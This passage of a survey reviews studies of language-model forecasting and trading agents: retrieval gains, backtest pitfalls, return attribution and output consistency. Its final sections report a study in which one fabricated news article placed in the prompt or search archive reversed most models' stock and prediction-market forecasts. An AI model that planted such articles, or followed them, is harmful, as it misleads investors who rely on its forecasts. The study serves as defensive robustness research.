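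If this is the first entry, *a* is 1.81 and *b* is 0. The usefulness of filings is 2.81 / 3.81 = 0.74, and the adjustment is 0.30 × 0.057 × 0.24 = 0.004. Without the 0.057 factor, a single lucky forecast would have led to an adjustment of 0.071. After many forecasts, *a* might be 40 and *b* 20, which gives an adjustment of 0.032. The program limits each adjustment to between −0.06 and 0.06, averages the adjustments for the three forecast periods and adds the result to a passage's relevance score. Since every passage comes from either news or a filing, only the difference between the two sources' adjustments can change how the passages are ranked.

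Zhao and Welsch tested this on 112,640 news stories about 89 companies from 2021 to 2023. They started with an empty memory and updated it using only outcomes already known at each point.

| System | Macro-F1 | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 0.438 | 0.046 |
| Source memory | 0.471 | 0.061 |
| Source memory, outcomes shuffled | 0.441 | 0.047 |
| Source memory, event types shuffled | 0.456 | 0.054 |
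| Ordinary retrieval, reader trained on past returns | 0.452 | 0.052 |
| Source memory, reader trained on past returns | 0.468 | 0.058 |

Random guesses that matched the class proportions would have a macro-F1 of about 0.33, so all these systems show some skill. The gain nearly disappears when the outcomes are shuffled, which is good evidence that the memory learned a real pattern. More than half of the gain in macro-F1 remains when the event types are shuffled, so much of what the memory learned was probably a general preference for one source. The higher rank correlation means that the system would pick the better of two shares about 52% of the time instead of 51.5%.

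The whole test period falls inside the training data of the reader, Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024 with a stated cutoff of December 2023. Zhao and Welsch did not test whether the model had memorized the returns. Memorization would raise the scores both with and without source memory, so it affects the difference between them less, but it could still affect that difference if some passages help the model recall an outcome.

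*Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) shows that the search step can also introduce hindsight into a backtest if the embedding model was trained on later text, although the effect on return forecasts was mostly close to zero. Every version in Zhao and Welsch's test uses retrieval, so the test also can't show whether the retrieved passages are better than none.

### Similar prices and similar economies

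Xiao and colleagues compared FinSeer, their system for retrieving past price sequences, with using no retrieval. The table shows how accurately FinSeer predicted whether prices would rise or fall the next day, along with the results for random sequences and for the best of the six other retrieval methods in each period.

| Test period | No retrieval | Random sequences | Best other method | FinSeer |
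|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–December 2015 | 49.6% | 48.1% | 51.8% | 52.1% |
| April–December 2020 | 49.7% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 53.8% |
| 2023 | 50.9% | 49.6% | 50.5% | 54.2% |

FinSeer raised accuracy by between 2.5 and 4.1 percentage points over no retrieval. Xiao and colleagues report a gain of 8% for 2020, but that compares FinSeer with the worst retrieval method, which scored 45.9%. Retrieving random sequences raised accuracy by 2.4 points in the same period, so more than half of FinSeer's gain over no retrieval may not come from finding the right sequences. In 2015, a long-established method that matches the shapes of price curves did almost as well as FinSeer.

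All three periods fall within the training period of the underlying Llama 3.2 model, and the test includes no comparison with an ordinary statistical forecaster. The results are therefore weak evidence that retrieving past prices would help a trader.

In *History Rhymes*, Khanna, Berger and colleagues (2025) search for past days with similar news and economic conditions, such as inflation and unemployment. They forecast with a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, instead of a language model. They fitted it to the S&P 500 from 2007 to 2023, then used it throughout 2024 to forecast whether Apple and Exxon Mobil shares would open higher the next day.

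The system was right on 45% of days for Apple and 51% for Exxon. Always answering "down" for Apple would have been right on 57% of days, and always answering "up" for Exxon on 54%. Nobody could have known in advance which answer to repeat, but a useful forecaster should come closer to these figures. A version without retrieval, which used only prices and other market figures, was better at separating rises from falls for both companies.

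The published examples suggest why retrieval didn't help. For Apple, the search returned 19 July 2018 and 31 January 2020 among the three best matches for days in January, February and September 2024. If the search returns nearly the same days regardless of the date, its results give the model little information about current conditions.

Khanna and colleagues emphasise trading results instead, and describe their system as the only profitable one. But their figures show that the version without retrieval also made money on Exxon. They also report a Sharpe ratio of 2.65 on Exxon for another version whose losses were larger than its gains, which is impossible if both figures cover the same trades.

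### News and live prices

Two tests on recent data measure whether news improves price forecasts. In *PriceSeer* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six models received a year of prices for 110 US shares up to 7 November 2025 and forecast the closing prices 3, 5 and 10 trading days later, all of which came after the models' training cutoffs. In one version, the prompt also contained ten recent news articles about each company.

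| Days ahead | Average error, prices only | Average error, prices and news |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.35% | 2.15% |
| 5 | 2.80% | 2.94% |
| 10 | 4.82% | 5.56% |

Adding news reduced the error of three-day forecasts by about 8% but raised the error of ten-day forecasts by about 15%. The ten-day error may have risen because the models predicted that the effect of the news would continue after the market had absorbed it. But all the forecasts start from the same date, so a single market-wide move in the following two weeks could have produced the pattern.

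Liang and colleagues don't compare the models with the simplest forecast, that the price won't change. A rough calculation suggests that this forecast would be about as accurate as the models over three days and more accurate over ten. If a share's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1.7%, its price typically moves by about 0.8 × 1.7% × √3 = 2.4% in three days and 4.3% in ten, so the forecast would typically be wrong by those amounts.

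In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) built an agent that can look up prices, market rankings and 2.1 million news articles. It forecasts returns over periods from 1 to 126 trading days. A forecast scores 0 if its direction is wrong. If the direction is right, the score is higher the closer the forecast is to the actual move. For example, a forecast of +3% scores 75 out of 100 if the share rises 5%.

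One study trained two Qwen3 models on tasks up to 2023 and tested them on 396 tasks from May 2025 to June 2026, after Qwen3's release. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 47.0 with news and 44.3 without it. News therefore helped a little, even though the model could still look up prices and rankings without it.

Another comparison separates the effect of finding evidence from that of using it. The untrained model scored 23.1 with evidence it retrieved itself and 31.2 with evidence the trained model retrieved, a gain of about 8 points from better searching. When the trained model read that same evidence, it scored 44.6, a further gain of about 13 points from better reading.

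These gains would probably be smaller in everyday use. The researchers used the outcomes to select the 396 tasks, including only cases in which the available evidence pointed towards what later happened. Investors don't know in advance which cases those are.

### Compared with ordinary statistical models

Guo and colleagues also scored all 412 candidate tasks from the last four months of the test, including those they had screened out. This gives a fairer comparison with a momentum rule, which assumes that recent price trends will continue. The table shows this comparison alongside the other two studies here that include an ordinary statistical model.

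| Target and measure | Best language-model system | Untuned language model | Ordinary statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover outcomes, balanced Brier score (lower is better) | 0.151 | 0.201 (GPT-4o) | 0.186 (XGBoost) |
| Returns over 1–126 days, score out of 100 | 35.2 | 26.6 (GPT-5.6) | 28.3 (momentum) |
| Returns on the filing day, rank correlation | – | 0.101 (Qwen3-32B) | 0.074 (ridge regression) |

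In the first two rows, the best system beat the statistical model only after its developers had trained it on the task. Training was not always enough, since the smaller of Guo and colleagues' trained models scored 25.9, below momentum. Claude Fable 5 scored 25.3 and GLM-5.3 scored 19.3.

The untuned models' scores on the selected tasks fell by roughly 15 to 45 points between the first test period and the last, while momentum's score stayed near 42. Developers released these models between June and August 2026, so their training data may have included some of the earlier outcomes.

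The filings study is the exception, because an untuned model beat ridge regression, a linear formula fitted to past returns. But the comparison uses the filing day's return and covers 2013 to 2024, years that Qwen3-32B's training data may cover. There is no published comparison with ridge regression for the cleaner next-day return. The models clearly beat a count of positive and negative words, whose correlation with the filing-day return was about 0.02 to 0.03 over the full period.

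Forecasting takeovers is therefore the best-supported use of retrieval. The outcome often depends on details in long documents, such as a regulator's objections or a large shareholder's opposition, which a table of 26 facts can easily omit. Search raised accuracy even more for forecasts of company results, but nobody has yet shown that these forecasts beat a simple extrapolation of the latest accounts.

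For share returns, retrieval typically adds 0.01 to 0.02 to rank correlation, or a few percentage points to the accuracy of up-or-down forecasts, though some of that gain may come from what the model memorised in training. When the only input is a series of past prices, a specialised statistical model is the safer choice. Xu and colleagues found no established advantage for language models in forecasting such series, and they cite a study in which removing the language model from several forecasting systems left accuracy unchanged or improved it.

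## Do these forecasts earn money once the future is hidden?

Most tests that hide the future from trading agents find that the agents earn little or nothing beyond the returns from exposure to the market and common investment styles. Some agents have beaten an index by a wide margin, but researchers who broke down such returns have mostly attributed them to rising markets and risky shares.

### From a correct forecast to a profit

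A correct forecast can earn little if the price moves before a trader acts. Wang measured how ten large US stocks moved in 2026 after headlines with new facts about earnings or company forecasts. Between the last price before the headline and the next day's close, the shares moved an average of 0.92% relative to SPY in the direction of the news. About 0.40 points of that came in roughly the first hour. A trader who bought or sold after that hour would have earned an average of 0.41% after costs, but the results varied so much that the true average could easily be zero.

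Trading costs can erase the gains from a small predictive advantage. Wang also had GPT-5.6 Luna score the tone of headlines, and its scores had a rank correlation of 0.021 with the next day's returns, which is small but unlikely to be due to chance. However, a trader who followed the ranking would have had to replace 82% of the top-ranked stocks every day. A cost of $2.70 on each $10,000 trade would have erased the gap in returns between the top- and bottom-ranked stocks.

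Whether forecasts earn money depends on position size as well as direction. Suppose a trader bets on 20 moves of 10% each and gets 11 right. Betting the whole account each time gives 1.1<sup>11</sup> × 0.9<sup>9</sup> = 1.105, a gain of 10.5%. If the trader borrows enough to multiply each move by five, the same forecasts give 1.5<sup>11</sup> × 0.5<sup>9</sup> = 0.17, a loss of 83%.

An agent can also win a contest by luck. If eight agents each have an even chance of making money, and their results are independent, at least one will finish in profit 99.6% of the time. A profitable winner is therefore weak evidence that any of the agents can forecast.

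### How a rising market can look like skill

An agent that picks large US shares at random will roughly match the market's return. SPY gained 12.1% between January and 11 November 2026, so such an agent with 80% of its money in shares would have made about 9.7% (0.8 × 12.1%), plus interest on its cash. In 2022, when SPY lost 18.6%, the same agent would have lost about 15%.

Holding cash can also look like skill. An agent with 44% of its money in shares and the rest in cash would have lost about 8% in 2022, beating the market by ten points even if its shares only matched the market.

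To separate these effects, Wang fits a formula to each agent's daily returns:

return above cash = alpha + b<sub>1</sub> × market + b<sub>2</sub> × size + b<sub>3</sub> × growth + b<sub>4</sub> × momentum + error

The size factor is the return of small companies minus that of SPY, and the growth factor is the return of the Nasdaq 100 minus that of SPY. Momentum is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. The b values measure how strongly the agent's portfolio moved with each factor, and alpha is the return that the factors don't explain, which is attributed to choosing shares well.

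### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang ran six models through a crash and rebound (2020), a falling market (2022) and a rising one (2026), in 91 runs total. After every fifth trading day, the agent received market readings, its own portfolio, and recent returns and indicators for 56 large companies, with up to three headlines for each. It could hold at most ten stocks and could not borrow. Its orders went through at the next morning's price, with trading costs included. Each period had "named" runs with real names and dates, and "blind" runs that hid them.

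The table shows average returns in the blind runs.

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
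| SPY | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

In the two years when the market rose, the only model to beat SPY was Sonnet 4.6, in 2020. All six models beat SPY in 2022, mainly because they held much of their money in cash. A simple trend-following rule made more than every agent in 2020 and 2026, although in 2020 both the rule and the agents benefited from a list of companies chosen with hindsight.

None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to +0.1%. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the return, counting both gains and losses as positive amounts. The other 22% could therefore be a loss. For example, if exposure added 7 points and poor stock picks lost 2, exposure would account for 7 / (7 + 2) = 78%.

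The individual trades were no better. Wang compared each one with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector on the same day. The agents' average ranking was 54 out of 100, while trades picked without skill would average 50. The agents also timed the 2020 crash poorly. On average, they had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February and 14% at its low in March. By the end of June, when prices had largely recovered, they had only 42% in shares.

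The agents were better at following instructions. In a separate test, a rule to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets cut the portion of GPT-5.6 Luna's portfolio held in stocks by 30 percentage points and its largest loss from a peak by 9 points, but did not improve its choice of stocks.

These results apply to small and mid-sized models that could not run their own searches. GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 might do better, especially with private data or smaller companies, whose share prices adjust to news more slowly.

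### Trading without the headlines

Wang then removed the headlines from the blind runs of two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in another version replaced each company's headlines with those of a different company. Both versions had 18 runs, each paired with an ordinary run of the same model in the same period.

| Change | Effect on return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No headlines | −0.3 points | −3.4 to +2.7 |
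| Another company's headlines | −2.2 points | −5.3 to +1.1 |

The agents earned about as much without their headlines as with them, but the intervals are wide enough that the right headlines could still have added a few points to their returns.

The models did use the news. In the ordinary runs, they gave it as the reason for 29% of their trades, and all five models that traded regularly preferred stocks with positive headlines. But the news score in their prompts had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with returns over the next five days. Bad news made little difference to what they sold, presumably because the share price had already fallen. They sold 31.4% of the holdings with a recent bad headline when they could see the headline, and 31.2% when they could not.

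Remembering past stock moves did not help the agents either. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training cutoff. It got the direction right 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the more common direction. Sonnet 4.6 also recalled much of 2022 (0.52), but Llama 3.2 3B recalled almost nothing (0.06).

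Yet GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts were no better when it was given the companies' names. Across all the models, named runs returned 1.3 points more on average than blind ones, and they had more market exposure. Luna's result fits the earnings forecasts in the FinCutBench study, where models from the same family could recall many outcomes but did not seem to use them.

### Agents trading crypto assets

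*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public record of agents in actual use. It describes two groups of agents, or fleets, that users set up to trade crypto assets, and was written by researchers at the company that runs them.

In the first fleet, 3,505 accounts traded real money in 12 memecoins (tokens based on jokes or internet trends) for 21 days, and 16.2% finished in profit. Every trade carried a 2.3% fee, so a coin's price had to rise about 4.8% between purchase and sale for the trade to break even.

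The second fleet had more than 500 agents and traded perpetual futures, contracts that track an asset's price and allow large bets with borrowed money. Most used simulated money at live prices. By 26 July the fleet had lost $217,000. It would have lost $148,000 even without fees, so fees accounted for less than a third of the loss. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of human retail traders on the same exchange.

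Position size contributed to the losses. The agents typically multiplied their exposure by five, whether the asset was calm or volatile. The median trade lost 0.11% in the calmest assets and 0.98% in the most volatile. A fixed rule of closing positions after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39 points, but not enough to make the agents profitable overall.

The second fleet's agents saw a list of nine assets that included the three biggest risers. They chose the third-biggest riser 1.75 times as often as the fourth-biggest, which was not on the list, although the two had behaved almost identically. A retrieval system that always gives a model five passages could steer its trades in the same way.

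This is weak evidence about shares. Memecoins have no earnings or accounts to look up, nearly all the agents used Qwen models, and the users chose many of the settings. The simulated trades also left out some real costs, so the second fleet's losses are probably understated. The human traders came from the exchange's leaderboard and may have been better than average.

### The best results so far

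*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, reports one of the most impressive returns. The researchers had ten models trade shares in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, from January 2024 to 10 April 2026, with the companies' names and the dates hidden. When asked to identify the companies, the best model got only 3% right at the first attempt. Five of the ten models beat the index.

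The table shows five of the agents and splits their returns into three parts.

| Agent | Total return | Market | Style | Choice of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.4% | +38.5 | +23.1 | −43.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 |
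| CSI 300 | +36.9% | – | – | – |

The three parts do not add up exactly to the total return because they are averages over several runs, while the total is from the median run. Qwen's entire gain came from market and style exposure. Opus 4.7 was the only one of the ten agents that did not lose money through its choice of shares, but its gain of 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful.

All ten agents gained between 12 and 29 points from style, including those that lost the most on their choice of shares. That looks more like a shared preference for volatile, recently rising shares, which happened to do well, than skill at choosing the right style. One ordinary forecasting model trained on earlier prices did as well as Qwen. It returned 86.6%, and its largest fall from a peak was 7.4%, compared with 24.5% for Qwen. Seven others returned between 29.6% and 73.7%, and two of those trailed the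 index.

*AI cannot pick stocks* (Klement, 2026) presents this study as evidence for the claim in its title. The study supports a narrower conclusion because its agents had only prices and trading volumes, so it does not test whether retrieving news or company accounts would help. Klement also says the test lasted 16 months, but it covered about 27.

The gain over the index was even larger in a contest called Rallies Arena. *AI交易成績驚豔 美國AI模型大勝標普500指數* (吳, 2026) reports that ChatGPT made 77.8% in six months with simulated money, while the S&P 500 gained about 13%. Grok made 60.7% and Claude 24.6%, but Qwen lost 28%. ChatGPT's lead of about 65 points over the index is too large to dismiss as the ordinary variation of a diversified portfolio. It could come from skill, or from a few volatile shares in a sector that did well. The article doesn't give the holdings or exposures needed to tell which.

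### Other backtests and live contests

Other tests are mostly less favourable:

- Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *StockBench*, found that agents could make money over four months but rarely beat simple strategies, even without trading costs.
- The FINSABER backtests cover two decades, and *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that the language-model strategies underperformed. Models may remember much of that period, which makes the result more striking.
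- Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan (2026), in *AI Managed Household Portfolios*, collected models' stock recommendations every day before the outcomes were known. The portfolios earned no significant abnormal return, and the models mainly recommended companies that were getting a lot of media attention.

Live contests also give poor results on the whole. In the latest completed round of Alpha Arena, eight models each entered four two-week contests in US technology stocks, with $10,000 per contest. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and together the models lost about a third of the money, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026). The same article cites a count of 11 AI trading contests in which at least one model made money every time, but the median model did so in only two. The next round of Alpha Arena, which will let models search the web, had not started by late November, according to Sina's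 *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026).

The winners also change from one contest to the next. Versions of Qwen came first in the Chinese study, Alpha Arena's first season and a currency-trading test described in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, but Qwen came last among the reported results in Rallies Arena. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) also found that success in one market did not carry over to another during 50 days of live trading.

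Public tests may miss the best systems. Hedge funds have better data and faster trading than most contest entrants, and a fund with a profitable agent has good reason to keep it secret. Such agents could therefore exist, but this reasoning isn't evidence that they do.

### How order execution changes rankings

A backtest has to assume when each order goes through and at what price. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, tested how much these assumptions matter, using five language models and seven simple strategies. All traded the same artificial prices, first with orders filled immediately at the closing price and then with a delay and higher costs.

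Xue ranked them by Sharpe ratio, first with immediate orders and then with the delay and costs, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.82 in calm markets but 0.21 in volatile markets, where about 26 of the 66 pairs changed places. Simple strategies took the top five positions with immediate orders, but language models took four of those positions with the delay and costs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from ninth to second.

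This was an extreme case, with only two assets and 12 trading decisions, and the 95% intervals for the two markets overlap. With ten assets, a similar comparison in volatile markets gave 0.85. Small differences in a short contest may therefore depend more on the simulator than on the model, so repeating the whole ranking under a second set of assumptions is worthwhile.

### How long a record would show skill

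Running the same agent twice can give very different returns. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of the same model over the same period ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average when they differed only in the random seed (the number that sets the program's random choices). The best and worst models' average returns in 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. GPT-5.6 Luna's six blind runs that year returned from 1.5% to 16.1%.

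Repeating a run averages out the model's own randomness, but not the luck of facing one particular market. The typical error in a single run's alpha was about 7.2 percentage points after roughly a year. This error shrinks with the square root of time, so the record needed for alpha to reach twice its typical error, the usual threshold for significance, is:

years = (2 × 7.2 / alpha)²

Even then, an agent with that true alpha would pass the test only about half the time. The last column shows the record length needed for an 80% chance of passing.

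| True alpha per year | Alpha equals twice its error | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1 year | 2 years |
| 10% | 2 years | 4 years |
| 5% | 8 years | 16 years |
| 2% | 52 years | 102 years |

These figures assume that the agent's skill and risk stay constant. An agent that takes more risk than Wang's would need a longer test. Even for agents as cautious as these, a two-week contest has a typical error of about 37 points a year (7.2 × √26), so it could detect only a very large alpha.

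Scoring individual trades can give an answer sooner, because one year contains many of them. Wang's runs included 9,101 buys and sells. Over the five days after each one, these decisions did 0.10% worse than SPY on average, with a 95% interval from −0.30% to +0.09%. An average advantage of more than about 0.1% per trade is therefore unlikely for these agents, although this result is little evidence of how they would do in a different kind of market.

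## How consistent are the answers, and what happens when a source is false?

Running a forecasting system again on the same evidence can change its answer, and a false source can change it far more often. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, found that a re-run changed 18% of a system's decisions about shares, while adding one fabricated article to the prompt reversed 82% of the forecasts that had contradicted it. Average accuracy barely changed, so a firm that tracked only accuracy would have missed the problem.

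### Asking the same question twice

The 18% comes from three models that each read five news passages and forecast a stock's return. Zhang and Stadie counted each forecast as up, down or "no call", meaning a move too small to act on. Running the system eight times and taking the median forecast cut the share of changed decisions to 9%, at eight times the cost. Steadier forecasts are not necessarily more accurate, and the single forecasts got the direction right only 48% of the time.

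*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) reports similar rates for agents that analysed artificial data and decided whether anything in it predicted returns. Two runs on the same data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time with Opus, 15% with Sol and 20% with Terra. The open model Qwen3-32B was much less consistent. On 20 datasets with a weak but real signal, its three runs all agreed only 15% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from three coin tosses.

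Answers can be far more consistent on narrower tasks. In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena (2026) re-ran a trading agent 150 times on the same news, and it made the same decision every time. The agent had little room to decide differently because it followed detailed trend-following instructions with almost no randomness in its output.

Average scores hide changes in individual answers between runs. *QuantEval* (2026) reports three runs each of three commercial models on financial questions, and each model's average score typically varied by less than half a percentage point. But if a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in each of two runs, anywhere from 0 to 40 of its answers could have switched between right and wrong.

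A bank may also need identical wording, because an auditor may ask it to reproduce an answer months later. Khatchadourian and Franco (2025), in *LLM Output Drift*, asked five models questions about the annual reports of Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan Chase, with 16 runs per test. They set the temperature to zero, which is meant to make a model always pick the most likely token. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and IBM's Granite-3-8B, produced identical text every time. The rate of identical output was 75% for Llama-3.3-70B, 56% for Mistral Medium and 12.5% for GPT-OSS-120B.

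This is a weak reason to choose a small model, because a single changed comma counted as a different answer and a model can repeat the same mistake 16 times. Khatchadourian and Franco also work for IBM.

Output can vary even at zero temperature because servers process requests in batches, and the size of a batch slightly alters the calculations. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this can change which one the model picks, and the model then generates the rest of its answer from different text. The search also adds variation if it returns equally ranked passages in a different order each time. Khatchadourian and Franco removed this second source of variation by fixing the order in advance.

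### When the question or the model changes

Small changes in the input can change a model's advice much more than repeating the same prompt does. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) reports that asking for investment advice twice with the same prompt moved the recommended share of stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing one answer about the customer's attitude to risk with the answer the same person gave on another occasion moved the share by 10.5 to 16.3 points on average. For people whose answer had changed, it moved by 24 to 35 points.

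Some of this variation is appropriate, because a cautious customer should get different advice from a bold one. But people do not answer questions about risk the same way every time, so a customer who returns a month later may get very different advice even if their circumstances have not changed.

In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), one model call wrote advice and a second turned it into figures. Most of the variation over five repeats came from the first call, so a firm could get more stable figures by storing the written advice instead of generating it again.

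Answers may also be consistent because models copy their source. In *Fin-Bias* (2026), models read an analyst's report and gave their own rating of the company. When the report included the analyst's rating, many models' average scores for following that rating rose above 90%. Agreement among models that read the same report therefore adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

Model updates are harder to study because the news changes at the same time. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (2026) reports repeated ratings of Spanish shares by commercial services, whose underlying models changed during the study. One service, Perplexity, does not disclose which model produced each answer. If its rating of a bank drops from 0.8 to 0.5, the cause could be bad news, a new model or chance. A firm can separate these causes by saving old questions with their retrieved passages and running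 them several times on both the old and new models.

### What an 80% forecast should mean

Even a perfectly repeatable system can give misleading probabilities. The table shows an invented record of 110 forecasts that a takeover would close.

| Stated probability | Forecasts | Deals that closed | Share that closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 23 | 58% |
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 95% | 20 | 13 | 65% |

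If the system were calibrated, about 40 of the 50 deals given an 80% chance of closing would have closed, but only 30 did. A calibrated system would do this badly about one time in 1,000 if the deals were independent. With only ten forecasts, it would have six or fewer successes about 12% of the time, so ten are too few to show whether a system is calibrated.

A trader who acted only on the 95% forecasts would have been right 65% of the time, hardly more often than one who acted only on the 60% forecasts. If the pattern continued, the firm could change every 80% forecast to 60%. This would improve the expected Brier score for those forecasts from 0.28 to 0.24, but the system would be no better at telling good deals from bad ones.

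GPT-4o made this kind of error in its takeover forecasts before Jajal and colleagues trained it on past deals. Every version they tested used retrieved material, so the result does not show how retrieval affects confidence.

### What retrieval does to confidence

*URAG* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2026) studied that effect with multiple-choice questions from fields such as medicine and programming, though not finance. The model gives each option a probability. Conformal prediction then keeps the plausible options, using a threshold set on other questions so that the right answer is among them about 90% of the time. Having fewer options left indicates greater confidence. For example, in a simple version that keeps options with a probability of at least 0.15, probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.12 and 0.08 would leave two options.

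They then added ten irrelevant documents to the ten the search had found. The table shows accuracy and the average number of remaining options for Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary retrieval.

| Questions | No retrieval | Retrieval | Retrieval plus irrelevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims made in conversations (DialFact) | 47%, 2.55 options | 72%, 2.05 | 47%, 2.36 |
| A large code repository (LCA) | 21%, 4.64 options | 76%, 2.46 | 22%, 4.47 |
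| Short programming tasks (ODEX) | 88%, 1.66 options | 86%, 1.69 | 85%, 1.64 |

On the conversation claims, irrelevant documents eliminated the gain in accuracy, but the model remained somewhat more confident than it had been without documents. The difference is small, and part of it may come from the method, because the remaining options included the right answer 93% of the time without retrieval and 90% with the irrelevant documents. On the code repository, confidence fell almost as far as accuracy. Irrelevant documents therefore don't always make a model overconfident, but a user can't assume that its confidence will fall far enough.

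Tests of stronger models with ordinary search results are more reassuring. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models, including GPT-5, between 5 and 100 documents per question. They measured how often answers with retrieval were at least as good as answers without it, whether more documents hurt, and whether the order of the documents mattered. All the models scored above 75%. Even with such scores, retrieval could still spoil some correct answers, and this test did not cover financial questions either.

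### Missing, conflicting and outdated evidence

Models are better at declining to answer when evidence is missing than when it is wrong. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) built questions from facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia in 2024. The models tended to say they did not know when the search found neither the current fact nor the old one, but they often gave a confident wrong answer when it found only the old one.

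Conflicting evidence doesn't reliably make a model cautious. On 41 of Zhang and Stadie's share questions, 68% of forecasts made from genuine news were too small to act on. The figure fell to 30% when the prompt included one false article, and was 31% when it included two that pointed in opposite directions. With two articles, 83% of the models' written explanations mentioned the conflict, but none hedged on the direction. A firm could have a separate program withhold any forecast whose explanation mentions a conflict.

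Ouyang and colleagues also measured the effect of an outdated passage when the correct one was present. Each reader received one correct passage, one unhelpful passage, and a third that was either unhelpful or outdated.

| Reader | Correct, without outdated passage | Correct, with it | Wrong, without it | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 81.1% | 4.3% | 14.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.4% | 66.9% | 4.9% | 18.7% |
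| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77.2% | 54.5% | 4.1% | 19.9% |

In the remaining cases, the models did not commit to an answer. The prompt gave the date of every passage and told the models to prefer the newest, so including dates is not enough. Putting the newest passage first raised the largest model's accuracy to 88.4% but lowered Qwen's to 41.4%. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may use dates better.

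Favouring recent documents in the search helped only partly. It reduced the chance of an outdated document among the top five from 88% to 50%, but it also reduced the chance of finding a correct one from 87% to 70%. In finance, old documents are often still useful, because calculating growth requires last year's revenue. However, a profit forecast from last quarter can mislead if it has been withdrawn. Labelling each forecast as current or withdrawn would therefore work better than a general preference for new documents.

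### One fabricated article

Zhang and Stadie tested the effect of deliberately false articles on forecasts for 183 stock questions and 308 prediction-market questions about sports, politics and the economy. They used stored archives of real news from 2026 and did not publish the false articles. Their main measure is the reversal rate, the percentage of forecasts that initially contradicted the false article but switched to agree with it. This rate has to be compared with ordinary variation, because 17% of such stock forecasts also switched in a re-run without a false article.

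Once the false article was in the prompt, the reversal rate was 82% for shares and 74% for prediction markets. Every model was affected, with rates on shares ranging from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20. A genuine new article in the same position changed 22% of decisions, while the false one changed 64%, so most of the effect came from the false claim itself. Sports forecasts were the least affected, at 51%.

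They also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems from public descriptions. The AIA Forecaster, from the hedge fund Bridgewater, uses ten search agents and a supervisor, while xAI's Grok system averages eight forecasts. The table shows the results for shares.

| System | Reversed when the article was in the prompt | Own search found the article | Reversed when using own search |
|---|---|---|---|
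| Single search, one forecast | 80% | 17% | 33% |
| AIA Forecaster | 54% | 88% | 33% |
| Grok system | 93% | 90% | 41% |

The AIA Forecaster was the best at resisting the article after reading it, partly because each agent also read about 21 other passages. But its many searches found the article so often that it was no safer overall than the single search. Its resistance also depended on its underlying model, and its reversal rate rose from 54% to 96% with Grok 4.20. Each archive held only about 3,000 passages, so these systems might find a given article less often on the open web.

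The system in effect followed the direction the false article suggested instead of making its own forecast. When that direction was wrong, accuracy fell from 50% to 15%, and when it happened to be right, accuracy rose from 46% to 86%. Because the article was right about half the time, average accuracy hardly changed, going from 48% to 52%, a difference that could be chance.

### Which defences help

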